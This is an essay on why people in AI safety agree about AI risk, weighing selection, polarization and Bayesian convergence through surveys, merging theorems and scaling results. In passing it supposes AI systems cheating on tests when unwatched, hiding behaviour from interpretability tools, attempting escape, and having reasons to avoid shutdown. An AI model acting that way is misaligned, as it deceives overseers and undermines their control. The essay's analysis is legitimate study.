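# Rational convergence on shared evidence as an explanation of agreement about AI risk

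## Three explanations of agreement about AI risk

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The safety field consists of the people who work on this problem and the communities around them, and most of them think the danger is real and large. In September 2026, for example, the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

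Critics tend to explain agreement about AI risk by selection (people who already worry about AI join the field and stay in it) or by polarization (like-minded people talk one another into stronger views). A third explanation is that people who see the same arguments and observations ought to reach similar beliefs. How much an outsider should defer to the field depends heavily on which of these accounts for most of the agreement.

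### What the field agrees on

The statement that AI risk is serious runs together four claims:

- Very capable AI is coming, meaning systems that match or outperform people at most intellectual work. Researchers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- Such AI may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue goals its developers did not intend.
- The chance of catastrophe has some particular size, such as 5% or 50%.
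- The problem deserves priority over other things that people could work on or spend money on.

In practice, a person can accept one of these claims and doubt another. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One respondent put the chance that humans achieve AGI at around 94% and the chance that misalignment would drastically reduce the value of the future at 2%. This respondent shared the view of nearly everyone in the field that AGI is likely, but disagreed with most of them about the risk from misalignment.

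There seems to be little dispute about the arrival of very capable AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Not all the signatories work on safety. Their number shows that the view is common, but not how many people reject it, because employees who doubted the premise had no reason to sign.

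Concern about misalignment is broad, but there is much disagreement about the details. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found that its sample of about 125 alignment researchers did not think the field was on track to solve the problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reported that many of the safety experts interviewed saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but that more of them opposed this view than the interviewers had expected. One of the 2026 polls in *what is the alignment community thinking*, by the research group CaML, asked whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to inspect a model's inner workings. Among voters on the Effective Altruism Forum, 84% agreed. A more specialized panel of 14 researchers was more divided, averaging only +0.4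 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought the tools would hold up if developers took reasonable precautions. The panel is small and, as CaML acknowledges, probably more interested in animal welfare than alignment researchers generally are.

Researchers disagree about the size of the risk. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. Bensinger, who worked in the field, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations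 would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Among the comparable respondents in 2021, 11 out of 19 (58%) did. He attributed some of the shortfall to changes in the field since 2017, but also counted it as evidence against his original forecast.

Public statements by well-known figures vary in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which compiles them from secondary sources, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, Dan Hendrycks above 80%, Paul Christiano at 46% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Some of this variation arises because speakers define "doom" differently. As Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a much lower threshold, counting more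 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. They surveyed 272 AI experts, not all of them safety researchers, and the panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. An expert could accept that figure and still think extinction very unlikely.

AI researchers outside the safety field also give widely varying estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked 1,321 of them about the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. The questions are not identical to Bensinger's, so the medians are only roughly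 comparable. The typical answer in the safety field is higher, and answers close to zero seem to be rare there, but safety researchers have not settled on a number either.

There is more agreement about priority, at least in general terms. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither it nor *Pacing the Frontier* gives a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sincerely sign the two statements, since a 2% chance of losing everyone is a very large risk by the standards of public safety. There is less agreement about what to put first within the field. CaML asked whether work on s-risks (outcomes with suffering on a vast scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. The forum's voters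 leaned against, while the panel leaned in favour, with a wider spread than on any other question it answered. Priority also depends on values and on what would help, so two people with identical beliefs about AI could still rank the problem differently.

Many people in the field believe that capable AI is coming, that misalignment is a real danger, and that the chance of disaster is too large to ignore. They don't agree on how large that chance is, so an explanation of their agreement only has to account for these three beliefs.

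### How evidence should change a belief

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. A prior is her credence before she takes some piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is her credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing credences, is simplest in terms of odds:

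posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader has a credence of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, in the claim that a common training method gives AI systems goals their developers did not intend. A laboratory runs a test in which the systems have a chance to cheat when nobody seems to be watching. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they cheat if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false (even well-behaved systems sometimes fail tests). The systems cheat. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, so her odds become 6 to 4 and her credence rises to 60%.

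If the systems had not cheated, the likelihood ratio would have been 40/90, and her odds would have dropped to 1 to 9, a credence of 10%. Before the test, she should expect cheating with probability 20% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). Her expected credence after the test is therefore 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, the same as her prior. So a test that could raise her credence must also be able to lower it. If she knows in advance that she will be more worried whatever the result, she is not treating the result as evidence.

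Differences between estimates can also be easier to see in odds than in percentages. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of catastrophe as 99%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9%, which implies odds about ten times as high. On Bensinger's question about misaligned systems, one respondent answered 2% and another 96%. Those are odds of 1 to 49 and 24 to 1, which differ by a factor of nearly 1,200. If the two respondents had the same evidence, they either started with very different views or disagreed sharply about what the evidence meant. Such a gap is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which shared evidence brought the whole field to one view.

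### Three routes to the same belief

Ten people in a reading group might each have a credence of 60% in the claim about training methods. They could have reached that credence in at least three ways.

Selection means that beliefs in a group are similar because of who joins, stays or leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose thirty people come to an introductory evening, ten with a credence of 60% and twenty with 5%. If the twenty find the discussion far-fetched and don't return, everyone left has a credence of 60%. Selection probably also occurred at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to differences in wording,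 answer format and date.

Enclave polarization happens when members of a like-minded group move further in the direction they already leaned because they talk to one another. In this version, the ten begin at 35%, well above their neighbours. They meet every week and discuss only arguments they all knew at the start. Each member takes the others' agreement as further support, and by the end of the year all ten are at 60%.

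Rational convergence means that beliefs become similar because people responded correctly to the same evidence. Here all ten would have a credence of 20% if they knew nothing of the laboratory's test. Five have read the results and are at 60%. When the other five read them, they multiply their odds by the same factor of 6 and also reach 60%. The example is deliberately easy, since the ten differ only in what they have read and agree on how to interpret it.

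An observer who meets the group afterwards sees ten people at 60% in every case. The histories differ in what would have happened if the AI systems had behaved well in the test:

| Route | Credences at the start | Credences at the end | Credences at the end if the systems had behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | ten people at 60%, twenty at 5% | ten at 60% | ten at 60% |
| Enclave polarization | ten at 35% | ten at 60% | ten at 60% |
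| Rational convergence | five at 60%, five at 20% | ten at 60% | ten at 10% |

The last column tests whether the belief is warranted. Evidence warrants a belief only if the person would have believed something different had the evidence been different. A belief can pass this test and still be unwarranted. A reader who jumped from 20% to 99% on the laboratory's results would pass, though a likelihood ratio of 6 supports only 60%. A warranted belief can also be false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. Much of the case for AI risk consists of arguments, where no experiment could have come out differently. For an argument, the test is whether the person would have noticed if a step had been invalid, and would then have kept her old credence.

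Selection explains why a group agrees, but not why each member holds the belief. The ten who stayed might have had excellent reasons for their 60%. Suppose they had all reached it through careful reading before the first meeting. If the evidence had been different, fewer people would have been convinced, and the group would have been smaller but just as unanimous. Each member's belief could pass the test even though an outsider could learn nothing from the group's unanimity. So if the safety field recruits people who are already worried, that doesn't show that the worry is baseless, but it does mean that near-unanimity within the field is weak evidence for it.

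In any real group, these causes work together. Selection affects which evidence people look for, and a conversation that hardens opinions can also pass on a result that somebody had missed. Odds give a way to quantify how much each cause contributed. Suppose the general public has a credence of 5% in some claim, or odds of 1 to 19, and the people who join a field start at 20%. Selection has then multiplied the odds by 4.75. A shared piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 takes the new members to 60%, and a year of talking among themselves doubles the odds, taking them to 75%. If they had no better grounds for their 20% than the public had for its 5%, the evidence accounts only for the factor of 6. A member of the public who responded correctly to the same evidence would move from 5% to 24%. She would have good reason to be much more worried than before, but not to be as confident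 as the field is at 75%.

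## When shared evidence makes rational people agree

In the reading-group example, five members caught up with the other five in a single step because all ten started from the same credence of 20%. Real people start from different credences. Whether shared evidence still brings them together depends on how strong the evidence is and whether they interpret it the same way.

### Two readers and six results

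Suppose a sceptic is 5% confident in the claim that a common training method gives AI systems unintended goals, and an agnostic is 50% confident. Both read about the same experiments. Each result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The results are also independent, in the sense that someone who knew whether the claim was true could learn nothing about one result from another. Each result therefore multiplies both readers' odds by 3.

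| Results read | Sceptic | Agnostic | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 | 19 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 75% | 61 | 19 |
| 2 | 32.1% | 90% | 58 | 19 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 96.4% | 38 | 19 |
| 4 | 81% | 98.8% | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 92.7% | 99.6% | 7 | 19 |
| 6 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 19 |

The first result widens the gap from 45 points to about 61, though neither reader has made a mistake. Tripling the odds moves a credence a long way in the middle of the scale and only a little near the ends. The agnostic starts in the middle, while the sceptic starts near the bottom and reaches the middle only after two or three results, when the agnostic has little room to rise. A group that has seen a little evidence can therefore look more divided than one that has seen none.

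The ratio of the two readers' odds stays at 19 throughout, because every result multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor. After six results, their different starting points make little difference to the percentages. The sceptic thinks there is a 2.5% chance that the claim is false, and the agnostic thinks there is a 0.14% chance, so they might still disagree about a decision that depends on that remaining doubt.

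The readers needed a combined likelihood ratio of 729 (six threes multiplied together) to get this close. Seven such results would bring even the respondents at 2% and 96% in Bensinger's survey within about 2 points of each other. If the six results were six reports of one experiment, the combined ratio would be 3 and the gap would stay at 61 points. If three results favoured the claim and three counted equally against it, both readers would end up where they started.

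### The merging theorem

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when shared evidence leads to agreement. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains it for two people who have different beliefs about an endless stream of observations and then watch the same stream. If they agree on which events have probability zero (a condition called mutual absolute continuity), each should expect, with probability 1, that their forecasts will merge. Merging means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized the theorem this way: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

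The theorem is about forecasts of further observations. Two people will agree about what produces those observations only if they also agree on how probable each observation would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. The sceptic and the agnostic met this condition, since both accepted a likelihood ratio of 3. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) covers cases like theirs, in which two people have different priors about an unknown quantity but agree on what each possible value would lead them to observe. Their forecasts merge if they agree on what is impossible. They will agree about the quantity itself only if its different values also predict different observations, because no amount of data can distinguish between values that predict the same ones.

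Merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One first expected heads on about 11% of flips and the other on about 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip were only about one percentage point apart. But the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagreed about the exact share of heads in the long run. By QuantEcon's approximation, reducing that difference to 0.05 would take nearly 14,000 flips.

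The theorem also describes only what each person should expect, which is weaker than a guarantee. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that a person's confidence that her opinions will merge with someone else's is worth nothing if events take a course to which she gave probability zero. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proved a version that doesn't rely on anyone's expectations, in which either the two forecasters converge or the outcomes discredit at least one of them. So if two people forecast the same long series of events and never come to agree, at least one of them should end up with a bad record. This is less helpful for forecasts of human extinction, which can happen only once, so forecasters who disagree about it can build up records only on related questions, such as how fast AI systems will improve.

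### Ruling out too much, or reading too little

A credence of exactly zero never changes, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. But someone who starts at one in a million would pass 50% after thirteen results like those the sceptic read. Nielsen and Stewart note that two people can be far apart and still satisfy the theorem's condition, or very close and violate it. For example, credences of 1% and 99% are compatible with merging, but zero and one in a million are not.

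*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for merging. Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when it holds only in part. Suppose a statistician thinks there is a 20% chance that a coin is exactly fair and an 80% chance that its bias could be anything. Her colleague also thinks the bias could be anything, but he gives zero probability to the coin being exactly fair. By Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, she should expect their opinions to merge with 80% probability and to end up as far apart as two opinions can be with 20% probability. If the coin is fair, she becomes more and more confident that it is, and he never does. Yet both will give heads on the next flip a probability very close to 50%, so opinions can fail to merge without any practical effect.

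Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require people to meet the condition. When there are infinitely many possibilities, as with the exact bias of a coin, people have to give some of them zero probability, but they don't have to choose the same ones. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* similarly argues that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs. For AI risk, this condition is probably the least troublesome, since few people in the debate claim to be certain either way.

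The requirement that both people see the same evidence is harder to meet. Suppose the sceptic loses interest after the first experiment, while the agnostic reads all six. The sceptic stays at 13.6% and the agnostic reaches 99.9%. They are now 86 points apart, nearly twice as far as at the start, although they agree about the meaning of every result they have both seen. People who doubt that AI is dangerous have less reason to follow research on the danger, so this could explain some of the disagreement between the safety field and its critics.

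### Doubt about what the evidence means

People can also see the same report and draw different likelihood ratios from it, because they trust its source to different degrees. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* retells an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which a Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if the drug were unsafe. They disagree about how likely he would be to say so if it were safe:

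| Viewer | Credence that the drug is safe, before | Chance of the same announcement if the drug is safe | Credence that the drug is safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3.2% |
| C | 90% | 99% | 89.9% |

The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of danger for viewer A, but almost exactly 1 for viewer C. So A, who had agreed with C and disagreed with B, ends up close to B and far from C. The same could happen when a safety researcher warns the public about AI. Someone who thinks safety researchers would issue warnings whatever they found has no reason to become more worried.

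*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people can fail to agree about how far to trust the evidence they share, even when that evidence is unlimited and their doubts about it are tiny.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their argument. Laboratories run an endless series of tests of whether a training method is dangerous, and each test gives either an alarm or an all-clear. Maria's credence that the method is dangerous is one third. She is 99% sure that the tests are right between 69% and 71% of the time. She gives the other 1% to the possibility that the tests are uninformative, in which case the share of alarms could be anything, whether or not the method is dangerous. Tom's credence that the method is dangerous is two thirds. He has the same kind of doubt about the tests, but expects them to be right about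 75% of the time.

Suppose that in the long run 70% of the tests give alarms. Maria expected this share if the method was dangerous, so she becomes nearly certain that it is. Tom had almost ruled out a share of 70%, so he decides that the tests must be uninformative and stays at 67%. If the share is 75%, Tom becomes nearly certain of danger and Maria stays at 33%. If it is 50%, both decide that the tests are uninformative and neither changes their estimate. Whatever the share is, they remain at least 33 points apart. Before the tests begin, each is almost sure that he or she will learn the truth and that the other will not.

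Maria and Tom agree about future tests because both expect the share of alarms to stay the same. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins therefore holds for them, but they can still disagree about whether the method is dangerous. In the same way, two people could accept every measurement in the scaling results of 2020 to 2023 and make the same predictions about the next model, yet disagree about whether any of it brought human-level AI closer.

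A more sensible person than Maria or Tom who expected 75% and saw 70% would conclude that the tests were slightly less accurate than she had thought. Acemoglu and colleagues find that whether people agree depends on how they spread their doubt. In their main example, agreement survives small doubts if people regard large surprises as extremely improbable, as under a normal distribution, but breaks down if the probability they assign to a surprise falls more slowly with its size. They also show that when doubts are small, two people's beliefs become very close and stay that way for a long period before growing apart again. Real researchers have limited evidence, so that middle period may be the relevant one.

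More evidence of the same kind can also make people trust it less. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that if inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, people will suspect a secret weapons programme. But if inspectors find it everywhere they look, people will begin to suspect that the instruments are faulty. A test for deceptive behaviour would raise similar doubts if every AI system failed it, even the simplest.

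### Moving apart on the same data

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that the same evidence can move rational people's beliefs in opposite directions, not just by different amounts. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

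This can happen only if some further belief affects what the data mean. If the data depend only on the hypothesis, and both people agree on how, both must move in the same direction, as the sceptic and the agnostic did. If the data also depend on something else, such as who is playing white, people who disagree about that other thing can move apart, even if they agree on how it, the hypothesis and the data are related.

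Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters crime and the other suggesting that it doesn't. Each side became more convinced of its original view. Psychologists have often cited this result as a clear case of irrationality.

In one of Jern and colleagues' explanations, both sides suspect researchers of bias. If most experts hold the correct view on deterrence, a study has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer. If most experts are wrong, their bias interferes and a study is equally likely to go either way. Alice has a credence of 80% that the penalty deters crime, and thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree that it does. Two conflicting studies are more likely if most experts are wrong, and because she thinks most experts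 probably reject deterrence, her credence in it rises to about 88%. Bob's credences are the reverse of hers, so the same studies lower his credence in deterrence from 20% to about 12%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out that the participants reasoned like this. To test how unusual such cases are, they also assigned probabilities at random to the kinds of situation in which people's beliefs can move apart. The beliefs moved apart in between 5% and 12% of the trials. Those figures depend on how the probabilities were drawn and don't measure how often beliefs move apart in real arguments.

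In a 1991 study, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and cared about whether operators could contain them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down at all. An AI system's failed attempt to escape its developer's control could be interpreted in the same two ways.

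Shared evidence can also make people who agree start to disagree. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give some proposition credences of 10% and 90%. They are about to toss a fair coin. The coin and the proposition "match" if the proposition is true and the coin lands heads, or if it is false and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, both people give a match a 50% chance. After they see the coin land heads, their credences in a match become 10% and 90%. Similarly, members of a group may have the same credence in a headline claim about AI but disagree about other claims that affect how they would interpret the next result. That result might then lead them to disagree about the headline claim.

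A failure to converge is therefore poor evidence that somebody is irrational. Bullock, who studied Bayesian models of political opinion, concludes that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. But Dorst emphasizes in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian theory rules out shifts that a person can predict in her own opinions. Someone who expects a year among safety researchers to make her more worried, and expects to respond to it rationally, should be more worried already. Dorst himself thinks such shifts can be rational, so he rejects some of the standard assumptions.

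### One reasonable credence or several

The sceptic began at 5% and the agnostic at 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether both could have been rational if they started with the same evidence. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits only one credence in a given claim, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes permits several.

Roger White argued for uniqueness and against permissivism in 2005. If a person's evidence permits her either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it, White argued, she might as well take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. The pill would leave her with a permitted belief, and she seems to have no reason to think that weighing the evidence would serve her better. Richard Feldman, writing about religious disagreement, concluded from uniqueness that people who have shared all their evidence and still hold opposing beliefs can't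 both be reasonable.

Thomas Kelly defends permissivism by drawing on William James's point that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and may reasonably care about these to different degrees. A person who is more afraid of error will wait for more evidence before believing something. This argument works better for outright belief than for credences, since a fear of error is no obvious reason to prefer 30% to 40%. But uniqueness is also very demanding about credences. It implies that if two careful forecasters study the same polls and arrive at 70% and 71%, at least one of them has made a mistake.

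In 2014 Miriam Schoenfield replied to White that people have different standards for judging evidence, and that more than one set can be reasonable. Someone who trusts her own standards thinks they are likely to lead her to the truth. She doesn't think this of a pill, so she has a reason to weigh the evidence instead. Schoenfield applied this to people who discover that they would have believed something else if they had grown up or studied elsewhere. If the evidence permits both beliefs, this discovery needn't make them less confident. Many safety researchers could probably make the same discovery about themselves, since they first met the arguments through a particular friend or university group.

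White's argument is strongest against the idea that the same evidence could permit both confident belief and confident disbelief. It is less persuasive against a modest range of permitted credences, because someone choosing at random within that range could not go far wrong.

Uniqueness and permissivism have different implications for a group whose members agree. Suppose everyone in a group has a credence of about 50% in some claim. If uniqueness is true and the members have the same evidence, an outsider should expect this agreement if they all reason well, or if they have all made the same mistake. If permissivism is true and the evidence permits anything from 5% to 50%, good reasoning alone doesn't explain why nobody in the group is at 5%. Something else must explain their similar standards, such as who joined the group or who taught them. The outsider could also reasonably stay at 5%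 herself while accepting that every member is rational.

This dispute matters less as the evidence gets stronger. If the permitted credences range from 5% to 50%, six results that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 narrow the range to between 97.5% and 99.9%, so even a permissivist should expect a close consensus. Safety researchers have not reached such a consensus about the size of the risk. A permissivist can regard many of their estimates as reasonable responses to the same evidence, while a defender of uniqueness has to conclude that the researchers have very different evidence or that most of them have misjudged it.

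### Updating on an argument

Standard Bayesian theory describes learning from arguments less well than learning from observations. An ideal Bayesian gives probability 1 to every logical truth and already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. So a valid argument from premises she accepts can't teach her anything. But real people often accept an argument's premises for years without noticing the conclusion.

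Suppose a reader has a credence of 90% that any AI system with long-term goals has some reason to avoid being shut down, and 80% that companies will build systems with long-term goals. She has never considered the two claims together, and her credence that companies will build systems with a reason to avoid being shut down is only 20%. Then somebody shows her that this conclusion follows from the two premises. By her own estimates, the premises have a 10% and a 20% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%. Her credence in the conclusion should have been at least 70%.

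She has learned from the argument that her credences don't fit together, but not which of them to change. She could raise her credence in the conclusion to 70%. Or she could decide that the conclusion is so implausible that she must have been too confident in the premises, and lower her credence in each premise to 60%, which would be consistent with a credence of 20% in the conclusion. Two readers could therefore study the same argument, agree that it is valid, and still hold very different views of the conclusion.

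Some theorists have tried to account for this kind of learning. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed treating "these premises imply this conclusion" as another claim a person can be uncertain about. By working through the argument, she can learn that the claim is true and update on it by the usual rule. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them and improves those probabilities over time.

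A reader who can't judge every step of a good argument can still treat its existence as evidence for the conclusion. She can compare the chance that somebody would have produced such a convincing argument if the conclusion were true with the chance if it were false. If those chances are 80% and 40%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a credence of 20% rises to 33%. But if many clever people have spent years looking for arguments for the conclusion, they would probably have found a convincing one whether or not the conclusion was true. If the chances are 95% and 80%, her credence rises only to about 23%. She should also consider whether anyone has looked equally hard for opposing arguments, since people who find the danger far-fetched seldom spend years writing about it.

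Someone who can follow the steps of an argument doesn't need to guess how hard people searched, but her conclusion still depends on how firmly she holds the premises. People who join the safety field have probably already accepted its usual premises, so a new argument from those premises is likely to raise their credence in its conclusion. An outsider unsure of the premises may respond to the same argument by rejecting one of them.

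## What the scaling results of 2020 to 2023 were evidence for

People in the AI safety field have observations in common as well as arguments. Between 2020 and 2023, they, their critics and everyone else who followed AI saw language models improve rapidly, mainly because developers built larger ones and trained them on more text. These results could have turned out differently, so they are the most plausible example of shared evidence that might have led people to agree about AI risk. How much agreement they could produce depends on which claims they support or undermine.

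### What researchers observed

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are: the less probability the model gave to the words that actually followed, the higher the loss. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, reported how the loss changes as a model grows. If a model has plenty of text and training time, the loss depends on its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions:

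loss = constant × (number of parameters)^−0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and for compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

These scaling laws were evidence against the hypothesis that returns to size would soon run out, at least within the range the researchers had tested. They gave little evidence about what a model with a lower loss could do. Nobody could tell from the curve whether a 16% reduction in loss would bring slightly better grammar or the ability to write software.

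GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. It could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. It got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of them. This was evidence against the view that each task would need its own specially trained system. It was weaker evidence about whether the model had learned to reason or only to imitate. GPT-3 got about 90% of five-digit additions wrong, which would be surprising if it had understood how to add.

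In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected part of the earlier work. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but was a quarter the size and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%.

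Chinchilla was mixed evidence about how soon very capable AI would arrive. Developers could get more from the compute they already had, which suggested faster progress. But they would need far more text than they had planned for, and the supply of good text is limited.

### Sudden or gradual

In June 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge in this way, safety tests on today's model reveal little about the next one.

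Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten words, and the model gets no credit unless all ten are right. If each word is equally hard, steady progress on single words looks like a sudden leap:

| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
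|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement was smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

The reply shows that developers can sometimes predict an ability if they measure the right thing, but not that the ability will arrive gradually in practice. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to someone defending a network.

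Later evidence from ordinary work favours gradual progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that performance rose continuously and broadly, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. This makes surprises in office work less of a worry, though an AI's ability to deceive an overseer might develop differently.

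OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so the scaling laws had held again. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its previous model had scored around the bottom 10%. Eric Martínez later argued that this comparison overstated GPT-4's performance. Even so, the result was hard to reconcile with the view that larger models would only write more fluently.

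The improvement has continued. Mertens and colleagues found that success rates on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters underestimated progress in the following period too. There is less agreement about whether AI will soon speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, six years of progress would happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions.

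### Arrival and danger

All these results concern what AI systems can do and how soon they will be able to do more. The risk of catastrophe also depends on what happens once such systems exist:

risk = chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe given such AI

The last term is the conditional risk. Suppose two readers follow the scaling results and both raise their credence that very capable AI will arrive this century from 0.4 to 0.8. One puts the conditional risk at 0.5 and the other at 0.01.

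| | Conditional risk | Risk before the results | Risk after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried reader | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Unworried reader | 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The readers now agree completely on how likely very capable AI is to arrive, and both have doubled their estimates of the risk. Those estimates still differ by a factor of fifty, and the gap in percentage points has doubled. More evidence of the same kind would hardly bring them closer. Even if the unworried reader became certain that very capable AI was coming, her estimate could not exceed 1%.

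The two terms aren't fully independent, because if very capable AI arrives early, there is less time to make it safe. Suppose someone puts the conditional risk at 20% if such AI arrives before 2050 and at 10% if it arrives later. If she raises her probability of an early arrival from 25% to 75%, her overall conditional risk rises from 12.5% to 17.5%. So news about timing can make a careful person more worried about the danger itself, though the effect in this example is modest.

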